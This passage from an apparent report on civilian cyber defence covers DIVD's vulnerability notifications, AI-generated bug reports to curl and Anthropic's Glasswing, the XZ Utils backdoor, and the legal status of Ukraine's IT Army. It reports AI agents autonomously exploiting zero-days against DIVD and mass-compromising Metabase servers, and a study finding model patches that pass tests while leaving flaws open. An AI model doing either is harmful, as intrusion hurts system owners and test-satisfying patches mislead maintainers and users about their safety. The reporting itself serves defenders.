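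Local units could help when a clinic in Lapland needs someone on site, which Kyber VPK cannot do because most of the country's security specialists work in the south. The units would also have equipment and a commander, but less freedom than Kyber VPK to publish a checklist or accept a request on the same evening. Svantesson and Haataja describe the units' training as a future plan and report no results from Rovaniemi. The most useful result to publish would be the number of conscripts and volunteers who could reach a victim within a day.

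### How DIVD finds and warns owners

A DIVD case usually begins with a flaw in a product that many organisations connect to the internet. A volunteer writes a "fingerprint", code that recognises the vulnerable software from a system's response, such as a version number on its login page. DIVD's servers send the same harmless request to many internet addresses and record which responses match the fingerprint. Volunteers then look for a contact for each matching address, send a warning with advice on fixing the flaw, and can scan again later to see which systems are still exposed.

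The person responsible for a vulnerable server can be harder to find than the flaw itself. The public register of internet addresses often names only the provider that rents out the address, so a warning may pass through a telecoms company and a web agency before it reaches the server's owner, such as a dental practice. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025), a review of large notification campaigns, treats reaching the responsible person and getting them to act as the essential part of the work. Researchers have repeatedly changed how they look up contacts and word their messages to do this better.

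The best-known case involved Kaseya VSA, a program that IT companies use to manage their customers' computers. A DIVD volunteer found several flaws in it, and in April 2021 the institute reported them privately to Kaseya so that they could be fixed before being published, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Kaseya was still working on fixes when the ransomware gang REvil exploited one of the flaws on 2 July. The attack spread through the IT companies to as many as 1,500 businesses.

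DIVD's volunteers then scanned for Kaseya servers reachable from the internet. They could recognise the program without logging in or opening files. They passed the addresses to Kaseya, national CERTs and other trusted partners, who could contact the owners. DIVD reported on 4 July that the number of reachable servers had dropped from more than 2,200 to fewer than 140 in two days, and to none in the Netherlands.

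DIVD was only partly responsible for that drop of about 94%, because Kaseya had also told its customers to switch their servers off. The flaw remained unfixed until Kaseya released a patch on 11 July, so owners had only taken their servers offline. The scans showed the CERTs which owners had not yet heard or acted, so staff could concentrate on the last 140 instead of calling everyone.

### What Dutch law allows

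Entering someone else's computer without permission is a crime in the Netherlands, and the criminal code has no general exemption for well-meaning researchers. Under a published policy, Dutch prosecutors consider whether the researcher acted in the public interest, went no further than necessary to show the flaw, and could have reached the same goal by a less intrusive method. Researchers run little risk of prosecution for checking a version number and emailing the owner, but they probably do risk it if they copy the customer database as proof.

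In 2013 a court applied similar tests to the politician Henk Krol, who had used someone else's password to open patient files at a medical laboratory. The judges accepted that exposing poor security could serve the public, but fined Krol €750 because he had gone further than he needed to. The limits on DIVD's scans are therefore part of its legal defence as well as a courtesy.

DIVD says in its annual report for 2025 that it is insured and that Dutch case law protects its unsolicited hacking. Every volunteer signs a contract that includes a code of conduct. DIVD scans servers worldwide, but its legal protection is limited abroad because a Dutch prosecutor's policy does not bind prosecutors in other countries.

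The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre has adopted practices that DIVD developed. But DIVD writes that government bodies face stricter rules on which scanning tools they may use, and do not actively attack individual servers. Volunteers can therefore sometimes run more probing tests than the state can. This is unusual, since volunteers in Estonia and Ohio gain legal powers only when an authority calls them in.

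### Whether owners fix the flaw

Scanning takes very little work per system. DIVD's 52 cases in 2024 covered an average of almost 9,800 addresses each. If a case took ten volunteers five full working days, they would spend about two and a half minutes on each address. Four responders working for two days at one town hall would spend 64 hours. This comparison makes scanning look better than it is, because responders work on the network itself, while the emails that scanners send sometimes go unread.

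*Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) gives figures for one large campaign, which DIVD did not run. Researchers looked for errors in the internet's address directory that could let an outsider change a domain's entries and redirect its visitors. In 2017 and 2018 they sent notices, including to 168 national CSIRTs, and gave each CSIRT a way to compare its progress with other countries. After three rounds, owners had fixed 97.96% of the vulnerable domains but only 53.59% of the vulnerable nameservers, the machines that hold the entries. Most likely, a few large operators fixed machines that served many domains, while many small operators did nothing. The small operators resemble the organisations that volunteers most want to help. Some owners would have made the repair without a notice, so the percentages overstate the campaign's effect.

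Hosting companies, which rent out space for websites, are an obvious place to send warnings in bulk. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed such companies to learn why repair rates stay low. Many considered flaws in a web application the customer's responsibility, so a warning could reach a competent security team and still not lead to a repair. A village association that rents space for its website may have nobody who understands the warning its hosting company forwards.

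Manufacturers do not always act either. DIVD reported flaws to the American company Sicomm in 2022 and again in early 2025 but got no answer. It published the case that April, and Sicomm patched one flaw after a meeting. Schneider Electric declined to fix four flaws in a car charger because it no longer sold the product. It offered owners a replacement and advice on protecting the charger.

### Working with the CERTs

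National CERTs can help volunteers reach the right people and be believed, which is the part of notification that volunteers do worst. A CERT has contacts among the security staff of its country's hospitals and utilities, and a warning from a government office looks less like fraud than an email from unknown hackers. Finland's national CERT is part of NCSC-FI, the cyber security centre inside the country's transport and communications agency. NCSC-FI publishes a description of its services in a standard format used by CERTs worldwide, so a foreign group can look up where to send a list of Finnish addresses.

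The exchange also works in the other direction, as with stolen passwords. Since 2024, police forces in several countries have seized criminal servers in a series of raids called Operation Endgame. DIVD's *StealC data available from Operation Endgame S03E04* (2026) reports that the Dutch police gave DIVD more than 27 million credentials collected by a password-stealing program. DIVD invited CERTs and company security teams to request the entries for their own domains. A CERT can then tell a ministry which of its employees' passwords have been stolen, so DIVD doesn't need a contact there.

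The same approach is a fallback when there are too many victims to contact individually. In November 2025 police seized more than 93 million records from another such program, Rhadamanthys, and DIVD's *Stay up to date* announced that DIVD would not write to each victim. The exchange still depends on each CERT's mandate. In the domain campaign, about 2% of the national CSIRTs replied that the problem lay outside theirs.

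### Why DIVD sends fewer warnings

DIVD's main activity shrank sharply after 2024. Its annual report and the statistics on its incident website both show the fall, but they give different figures for its size.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, annual report | 52 | 18 | not yet published |
| Cases, website | 45 | 28 | 9 |
| Addresses warned, annual report | 508,391 | 46,405 | not yet published |
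| Addresses warned, website | 509,098 | 90,304 | 4,033 |

The figures for stolen credentials are less reliable, and they don't count the people warned. For 2025, the annual report gives 1,568,436,120 and the website gives 156,843,612, exactly a tenth as many, so somebody probably added or dropped a digit.

The fall is partly because the Dutch cyber agency and others now do similar scanning, much as Finnish officials took over the Vastaamo checklist. DIVD calls itself a victim of its own success. Its volunteers have moved towards work that needs more expertise, such as finding new flaws in chargers and solar equipment, and a count of warned addresses does not measure the harm this work prevents. One flaw in the online portal of the solar company Growatt let a person with a free installer account take control of other people's installations. In theory, an attacker could have switched many of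 them off at once and disrupted the power grid.

Staffing was also a factor. DIVD had 172 volunteers at the end of 2025, up slightly from a year earlier, but its incident team had too few experienced members. Volunteers often preferred to work outside their professional field, which left gaps in dull but necessary jobs such as running servers. The institute responded by recruiting for specific vacancies, and its IT department grew from 9 people to 50.

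DIVD's more serious problem is money. Its *Financieel Jaarverslag 2025* records income of €127,854 and costs of €285,880. Reserves from a subsidy by the NCTV, the Dutch national coordinator for counterterrorism and security, covered most of the gap, but that subsidy has ended. None of the institute's managers has received pay since January 2026. Ten months later, NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026) warned that AI was accelerating the threat and that Dutch organisations' resilience was not growing as fast. DIVD's annual report mentions automated processes but no use of AI in its scans.

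### An AI agent breaks into DIVD

In September 2026 attackers broke into DIVD's own systems. Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, reports that they used two previously unknown flaws in Zammad, the institute's helpdesk software. They gained full control of the helpdesk server within seconds, copied data and reached other services. DIVD noticed suspicious activity on 24 September and contained the intrusion, partly because its network was divided into separate parts. But the attackers had already taken volunteers' email addresses and possibly other contact details. Criminals could use these to impersonate DIVD, which would make system owners trust its warnings less.

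DIVD attributes the attack to an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps on its own. The attackers' scripts contained notes justifying the agent's actions, which a human intruder would be unlikely to write. The notes are good evidence that a model wrote the scripts, but weaker evidence of how much a person directed it. DIVD opened a case on the Zammad flaws and urged every user to update or go offline. *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* (Lahousse, 2026) reports that DIVD later identified the tool as ARTEX, one of several attack frameworks that let an AI model carry out most of an attack.

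Most such attacks need no unknown flaws. Lahousse describes a French-speaking criminal whose agent attacked 19,979 installations of Metabase, a program for analysing company data, and took control of 1,093 of them. The AI model cost about $27, according to the criminal's own accounts. The attacker in effect ran the same kind of search as DIVD, which would have sent warnings instead of breaking in.

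Notification can prevent this kind of attack if the owner receives the warning and acts on it before the attacker scans. DIVD opened its case on React2Shell, a severe flaw in widely used website software, on 8 December 2025, five days after the flaw became public. Attackers had begun using it within hours of its disclosure.

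## Open-source maintainers and AI-found software flaws

DIVD's volunteers have to find and persuade the owner of every vulnerable system, but open-source maintainers can fix the shared code itself. The fix then reaches every system that installs the new version. The Stack's *curl takes security reports summer holiday* says that curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over networks, has at least 20 billion installations. Seven people assessed curl's security reports in 2025.

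Unpaid maintainers are civilian defenders, much like members of a state cyber corps. But in *ignore the slop*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), writes that no law forces the project to fix flaws. The team feels bound to fix them by its reputation and its duty to users, and a few members also sell support to customers who expect secure releases.

AI has made software flaws far easier to find, but it has helped maintainers much less with checking the reports and repairing the code.

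### The path of a flaw

Suppose an AI tool finds that a malformed reply from a server makes curl write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. An attacker who controls the server might be able to crash curl or run commands on the victim's machine. The finder reports the flaw privately to the curl team, which triages it by deciding whether the error is real, whether an attacker could trigger it and how urgent it is.

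*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl project handled reports of security flaws at the time. Someone replied within an hour on average, but assessing a report took several people anywhere from hours to days. If the flaw was real, they agreed on its severity with the reporter, drafted a patch, worked out which versions were affected and wrote a public advisory. curl normally publishes a release every eight weeks. About a week before the release containing the fix, the team privately told the makers of open-source operating systems so that they could prepare their own updates.

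Maintainers do not control when a repair reaches users. A town's server gets it only after its operating system's supplier has packaged it and someone has installed it. A manufacturer that has built curl into a television must send out its own update.

| Step | Who does it | Where AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers, companies, users and attackers | Greatly, by reading code and testing suspicious parts |
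| Report | The finder | Greatly, by writing the text and a program that triggers the flaw |
| Triage | Maintainers | Little so far, because models misjudge severity |
| Patch | Maintainers, sometimes the finder | Partly, by drafting code that people must review |
| Release | Maintainers, then software distributors | Partly, by reviewing code before publication |
| Installation | System owners and product manufacturers | Little, if nobody looks after the system |

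In the talk slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) notes that a flaw is usually quick to fix once the team has confirmed it. Triage takes longer, especially for better reports, which the team cannot dismiss at a glance. AI therefore speeds up the steps before triage and leaves maintainers with a longer queue.

AI also makes delay in installing updates more dangerous. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that whenever curl publishes a set of fixes, researchers run models over them to look for omissions and similar mistakes elsewhere. Attackers can do the same, then use what they learn against systems that have not installed the update.

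### Can AI write the patches?

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source code without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the code. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, so a volunteer project could afford such a tool if somebody else set it up.

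A contest is easier than maintenance in one respect, because the organisers knew which flaws they had planted and could test whether a patch removed them. A maintainer must also judge whether the patch breaks programs that rely on the old behaviour, and whether the team can look after the new code for years. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the strongest results for AI in monitoring and repair still come from controlled or pilot settings. It recommends that Congress fund open-source projects for this work.

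*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, security researchers at the password company 1Password, describes a harder test. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying error in place.

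The researchers chose difficult flaws, and OpenAI has since released the much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results probably understate what AI can do with an ordinary bug at the end of 2026. But a patch that passes its tests and leaves the flaw open is especially dangerous when the reviewer is tired. The maintainer may close the report, and owners will install the update believing they are safe.

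### Project Glasswing and its backlog

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software, and it also scanned open-source projects itself. By 2 November, its dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws, of which Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026).

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of these findings in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted 217 that Anthropic had marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. Garrity concluded that fixes had stalled and that Anthropic was shifting triage onto the volunteers it had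 promised to help.

Anthropic did not answer Poireault's request for comment before publication, but its dashboard shows a higher number of fixes, 629. The dashboard showed 97 in May, according to a message on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), and 421 around the start of September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). By this measure, maintainers fixed about 200 flaws in the two months in which the ledger gained 15.

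Neither side has explained the gap. Garrity suspects that nobody checks the ledger carefully. His research suggests that it undercounts, since he found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger's fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. The dispute makes little difference to the backlog, which is 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws by Anthropic's count and 4,866 by VulnCheck's.

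Anthropic attributes the slow progress mainly to a shortage of people. It pays six outside security firms to reproduce each finding before a maintainer sees it. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report all the confirmed flaws. It also calls the number of patches a lagging indicator, because patches take a long time to create. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of all the reports they received.

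The other 3,225 reports went directly to maintainers without the firms checking them, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all reports. In October Anthropic turned this into a regular service called OSS Scanner. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that projects that sign up get free periodic scans by the company's strongest models, and that no human reviews the results before they are sent. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That excludes many of the overstretched projects that most need help.

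### Why an open report may not be a danger

The 4,866 open reports outnumber the flaws an attacker could exploit, because some describe errors in code that an attacker cannot reach, some describe behaviour that the maintainers consider harmless, and some are duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that the company lowered its total of reported flaws in November after finding that many were duplicates of its own earlier findings.

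Anthropic's "true positive" rate of 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed as real, including duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. It does not measure how many of the findings are dangerous. Severity ratings are also uncertain. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainers' figure is still large, though it could be inflated if they are more likely to rate flaws they consider worth an advisory.

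Attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs that Garrity traced to Anthropic. It is too early to tell whether they will exploit the rest, as with other recently published flaws. Owners may have installed some of the fixes before anyone tried to exploit the flaws.

### How AI changed curl's workload

curl's maintainers first met AI through false reports. One example in Stenberg's slides described a flaw in a function that did not exist, backed by an invented record of a crash. The team asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people soon stopped admitting it. Banning them failed because they could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped its bug bounty, which had paid for confirmed flaws, and it also left HackerOne, the website through which it received private reports. It later returned to HackerOne, but curl's disclosure policy still rules out rewards.

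False reports had practically disappeared by spring, and Stenberg now objects when people call the reports "slop". He writes that they are usually accurate, though far too long, and often include a working demonstration of the problem. All of the hundreds of reports that curl received in the months before October 2026 involved AI in some way. Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who only wanted money, but it did not reduce the number of reports for long.

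Engineers at the company Aisle used AI tools on curl's code for about a year and found 35 flaws that the project confirmed and published, more than any other group or person. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) notes with gratitude that they also wrote dozens of changes to the code. This help reduces the maintainers' workload because skilled people check the findings and stay to work on the repairs.

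Most reporters leave that work to the team. In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week. Just over a year later, it received about ten a day for several days, according to *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). If each report took four hours of the team's time, ten a day would occupy five people full-time, not counting the time needed for repairs.

To rest, the team accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, although customers with paid support could still get help. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. A pause like this protects volunteers from exhaustion, but flaws that researchers find during it stay unreported until it ends, and attackers may find the same ones.

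Some of the reports that followed were urgent. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the team would bring its next release forward to 14 October because of one high-severity flaw, only the third since 2021. Two days later, the number of flaws due for repair had risen to 24, a record for one release. In *Daniel's week, October 9, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) adds that he also had to copy the fixes into three older versions the project still supports.

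The best detailed test of unreviewed reports came in November. curl had joined OSS Scanner, and on 5 November Anthropic sent it 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. Press reports at the time used a partial count. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdict on all of them:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
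| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report recommended a patch that would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, and Stenberg considers them high in quality, although he thinks bugs were too readily labelled as vulnerabilities. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, and the project had recently raised its own threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often people had to analyse the problem and write the fix themselves. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the reported problems still needed attention.

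These proportions may not hold across the whole Glasswing ledger. Researchers have audited curl far more often than most projects, so its remaining flaws may be unusually minor. A less audited library could have more serious flaws and nobody to assess them.

Stenberg wants curl to keep considering AI reports, because an attacker can exploit a real flaw however someone found it, but to refuse reports of vulnerabilities that would never hurt anyone. Models now try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, often in a sequence no real program would use. If the scanner keeps producing trivial findings, the project may stop using it.

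On 26 October the project also began to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public. More than 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity. Anyone can now comment on whether such a report describes a real vulnerability, propose a fix or check the advisory (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). A member of a state cyber corps could do this in a free evening without joining the project.

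Attackers can read the same discussions. Previously, the team published minor fixes early without mentioning that they concerned security. Now a flaw reported just after a release could be public for almost eight weeks before the next release. Stenberg acknowledges the risk and accepts it only for flaws below high severity. Public handling doesn't reduce the work each report requires, so it will help only if enough competent people take part.

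### XZ Utils and the cost of misplaced trust

The 2024 attack on XZ Utils showed how an attacker can exploit overworked maintainers' need for help. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and without pay. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes.

The next year several little-known accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained about the project's slow progress and urged Collin to appoint another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. Jia Tan kept contributing and gradually gained the right to approve changes and publish releases.

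Jia Tan used that right in February and March 2024 to publish two versions with a backdoor, hidden code that gives an attacker secret access. Most of it was in files that looked like test data. A script in the downloadable release, but not in the public code, extracted it when someone built the software. On certain Linux systems, the attacker could then run commands without a valid password through SSH, the service administrators use to log in remotely.

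Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March 2024. By then, only test and early-release versions of the major Linux systems included the backdoor, so few production servers were at risk. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Collin regained control of the project and removed the malicious code. The backdoor had targeted logins through OpenSSH. Some Linux suppliers had made OpenSSH load a large library to get one small function, and that library loaded the code from XZ. OpenSSH later built in the function itself, which removed the route the attacker had used.

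Some projects follow release practices that would make the same method harder. According to Stenberg's slides, curl's team keeps unreadable binary files out of its code, which leaves fewer places to hide a program. It also makes its releases reproducible, meaning that anyone can rebuild the download from the public code and compare the two. This comparison would reveal a script that existed only in the download, but small projects may have nobody to do it.

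Attackers can still exploit maintainers' trust, and AI may have made this easier. Jia Tan spent more than two years building a reputation, mostly through real work. A model can now write plausible changes and friendly messages for many projects at once. curl has seen a steep rise in AI-assisted contributions, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors do not understand what they submit. The project now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time. The limit is meant to protect quality, but it also slows anyone trying to build a false reputation.

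Projects can reduce the risk by accepting help from strangers without giving them control over the code. A stranger who tests a bug report or comments on its severity cannot insert code. Letting someone approve changes or publish a release requires much more trust, and XZ had no check on its new maintainer comparable to the two referees that Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit requires.

### Proofs that rule out whole classes of flaw

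A machine-checked proof can show that a particular kind of error is impossible in a defined piece of code. Finding flaws one at a time cannot show this, because others may remain. Whoever writes the proof first states a property precisely, for example that a program never reads or writes outside its own memory. They then write an argument that covers every permitted input, whereas an ordinary test covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. A separate program checks each step of the argument.

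Machine-checked proofs about software used to take too much expert work for volunteer projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts about 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs that violated the property it was trying to prove.

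Proofs appeal to maintainers mainly because they need less triage than bug reports. The checker has already confirmed the argument, so maintainers can concentrate on whether the stated property is the right one. If the proof rules out memory errors in the code that handles incoming data, reports of such errors in that code should stop.

The proofs cover less than one might expect from the number of libraries. One concerns a library for chips that use RISC-V, an open processor design. It shows that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error, but only if they run one task at a time and their inputs stay within a set size. The proof applies only to the version of the code that was checked, so a later change may require a new one.

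A proof also rules out only errors that violate its stated property. Anthropic's dashboard lists several memory errors in wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections, and a proof of memory safety could rule these out. But the most serious kind of wolfSSL flaw listed there let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites, and a program can accept a forged certificate without making a memory error. To rule that out with a proof, someone who understands certificates would have to state exactly what the library must reject.

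## Ukraine's IT Army and the legal status of civilian volunteers

Open-source maintainers, like most volunteers, are normally subject only to the ordinary law of the countries where they work. In a war, civilians who work on computers may also come under international humanitarian law, which limits conduct in armed conflict and whom the enemy may attack. Ukraine's IT Army made this a practical question for a very large number of people. It mainly attacked Russian systems, so its record is better evidence about mobilising a crowd than about defending networks.

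### A public call for hackers

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked volunteers to join an "IT Army" on Telegram. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) reports that the channel had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. That figure overstates the number of attackers, because anyone could subscribe just to read the posts.

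Administrators used the public channel to post Russian targets and links to ready-made tools for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic and had also been used against Estonia in 2007. The targets included banks, online pharmacies, food delivery services and the Moscow Stock Exchange. A smaller in-house team, which probably had links to Ukraine's defence and intelligence services, operated out of public view.

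Svantesson and Haataja call this method "control via objectives lists". A government publishes what it wants done, and volunteers choose whether to do it. The method needs no vetting or chain of command, but the enemy can read the list too, and they consider infiltration almost certain. This is a serious obstacle to using an open crowd for defence, because defenders may need the passwords to a Ukrainian ministry's servers, which nobody should give to strangers. Volunteers can flood a Russian website from home without such access.

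### How quickly the crowd lost interest

Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, measured what civilian hackers did from January to June 2022. They collected about 358,000 reports of defacements, in which an attacker replaces a website's content with a message, and records of 1.7 million denial-of-service attacks. They also analysed 441 announcements on the IT Army's channel, with about 58,000 replies, and interviewed two members of defacement teams.

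Russian sites accounted for 0.6% of the world's website defacements on the day before the invasion and 14.5% on the day itself. That was only 209 attacks, and one person carried out 178 of them. The increase lasted about two weeks. Denial-of-service attacks on Russia rose about a week after the invasion and fell sharply after roughly a month. One interviewee said, "I join fast and leave fast." Most defacers did not mention the war. About 5% of the defacements of Russian and Ukrainian sites carried a message supporting Ukraine and 2% one supporting Russia, while 46% were for amusement or reputation.

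The IT Army's announcements had little influence on website defacers, who hit only 59 of the 3,845 addresses and domains it promoted, none of them on the day of the announcement. The announcements had more influence on denial-of-service attacks, which were recorded against 707 of the 2,291 promoted internet addresses. Reactions to the announcements declined after the first few weeks, and by early 2023 the group's channel had shrunk from more than 300,000 subscribers to about 200,000.

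The study probably undercounts the IT Army's attacks, because its denial-of-service data cover only attacks that bounce traffic off other people's servers and miss traffic that volunteers sent straight from their own computers. Neither interviewee's team was active in the channel, so the interviews help explain why the defacers lost interest more than why the IT Army's volunteers did. The falling number of reactions is better evidence of the volunteers' loss of interest.

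Later evidence suggests that organised groups lasted longer than casual volunteers. Saito and colleagues note that the pro-Russian groups KillNet and NoName057(16) kept attacking Ukrainian and Western targets. In *From hackers to tech companies*, Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025) report that analysts have counted dozens of civilian hacker groups in recent conflicts, some of them professionally organised or sponsored by states. Their targets have included banks, hospitals and transport. These accounts show that civilian hacking in wartime continued after the first wave of enthusiasm passed, but they do not measure the IT Army's later activity and so do not contradict the finding about casual volunteers.

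### When a civilian takes part in hostilities

The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, except while they are themselves taking a direct part in the fighting. Lawyers call this direct participation in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, published guidance in 2009 on what counts as direct participation. It is influential but not a treaty. As Saito and colleagues explain, an act must meet all three of its conditions:

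- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and objects that the law protects.
- **Direct causation.** The act causes the harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
- **Link to the conflict.** The purpose of the act is to support one side by harming the other, so an ordinary theft during a war does not count.

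Causation is the most technical of the three. In a drone strike, both the person who marks the target and the person who fires take a direct part. So does a lookout at an ambush, even if the ambush would have succeeded anyway. Financing weapons or assembling bomb parts does not count as direct participation, even if the attack could not have happened without it. Distance in time or space does not matter, so a person who lays a mine can be a direct participant even if it explodes weeks later.

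While civilians take a direct part in hostilities, the enemy may lawfully attack them, with missiles as well as by computer. ICRC (2023) adds that the equipment they use may also become a military target. If captured, they are not entitled to prisoner-of-war status and can be prosecuted for acts that would be lawful for a soldier. When in doubt, an attacker must presume that a civilian is still protected from attack. But it is hard to tell from outside what someone at a keyboard is doing, and volunteers cannot rely on the enemy to apply that presumption.

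### When a state answers for its volunteers

A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, which Svantesson and Haataja say include volunteer units that belong to the armed forces or that a national or regional government runs. The United States could therefore be responsible if an on-duty member of an American state cyber corps destroyed a hospital's server abroad.

A state is responsible for a private group's actions only if it instructed or directed the group or had effective control over the operation. Funding or training the group is usually not enough. A state should also not knowingly let people use its territory to harm other countries, although lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends to cyber operations.

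The IT Army is a borderline case for state responsibility. If its administrators acted for the Ukrainian government, posting a bank's address and asking people to flood it with traffic looks like a specific instruction. Ukraine could then be responsible if an attack on a listed target broke international law. It would be much harder to hold Ukraine responsible for people who ignored the list and defaced Russian websites they chose themselves.

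### How joining the armed forces changes a volunteer's status

Members of the armed forces, including volunteer corps that belong to them, are combatants. They cannot be prosecuted for lawful acts of war, and they become prisoners of war if captured. But they lack civilians' protection from attack, even when they are not conducting operations.

Members of a group outside the armed forces can also be combatants, but only if the group has a responsible command, wears a distinctive sign, carries its arms openly and obeys the laws of war. Hackers cannot easily meet these conditions, since an opponent cannot see a distinctive sign over the internet. The IT Army also had no obvious way to discipline the subscribers to its open channel.

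A rare exception, the *levée en masse*, covers inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader before they have had time to organise. Experts disagree about whether it could apply to the IT Army. At best, it would have covered Ukrainians in unoccupied territory during the first days of the invasion, but not supporters in other countries. Estonia's cyber volunteers would probably have a clearer status, because they belong to a military organisation whose wartime commander also leads the regular forces.

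### Three volunteers in the same war

A volunteer who restores a hospital's patient files after an enemy attack causes the enemy no military harm, so the work does not meet the first condition and the volunteer keeps full civilian protection. The same would apply to a DEF CON Franklin volunteer who repaired a water plant's controllers after an Iranian attack in 2026, while Iran and the United States were at war.

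A second volunteer defends a military network. Whether this counts as direct participation in hostilities probably depends on the task. Installing updates on army servers in a quiet week resembles other work that maintains an army's capacity, which the guidance treats as indirect participation. Expelling an intruder during a battle from the network that directs artillery would probably be direct participation, because it defeats an enemy operation in one step. Even a volunteer who only installs updates is in danger at a military headquarters, since the enemy may lawfully attack the building.

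The third volunteer joins thousands of others in flooding an enemy bank's website. The link to the conflict is clear. One person's traffic might not take the site down, but it could be an integral part of a coordinated operation if everyone follows the same target list at the same hour. The harm condition is doubtful because a bank is normally a civilian object, and a few hours offline destroy nothing and may not affect the army. The volunteer may therefore keep protection from attack, unless the flood damages the bank's systems or disrupts a service the army relies on.

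Keeping that protection does not make the flood legal. The flood may be a crime in the volunteer's own country, and if it is serious enough to count as an attack on a civilian object, it also breaks the law of war. The law of war does not forbid civilians to hack an enemy army, but they can lose their protection by doing so, which means volunteers may be safest when they attack unlawful targets.

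### The Red Cross's eight rules

In October 2023 the ICRC published eight rules for civilians who carry out cyber operations in an armed conflict. In shortened form, they are:

1. Do not direct cyber attacks at civilian objects.
2. Do not use malware that spreads by itself and damages military and civilian systems alike.
3. When planning an attack on a military target, do everything feasible to limit its effects on civilians.
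4. Never carry out a cyber operation against a medical or humanitarian facility.
5. Do not attack anything the population needs to survive, such as drinking water systems, or anything that could release dangerous forces, such as a dam.
6. Do not threaten violence in order to terrorise civilians.
7. Do not encourage others to break the law of war.
8. Obey these rules even if the enemy does not.

The ICRC counts an operation as an "attack" if it can reasonably be expected to damage, disable or destroy objects, or to injure or kill people. Breaking in to read information is not an attack, and it is debatable whether a brief flood of traffic "disables" a bank. The fourth rule forbids every kind of operation against hospitals, so it applies whether or not the operation is an attack. The ICRC's example of breaking the seventh rule is sharing technical details in a channel to help others attack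 civilian institutions, which is awkward for the IT Army's administrators.

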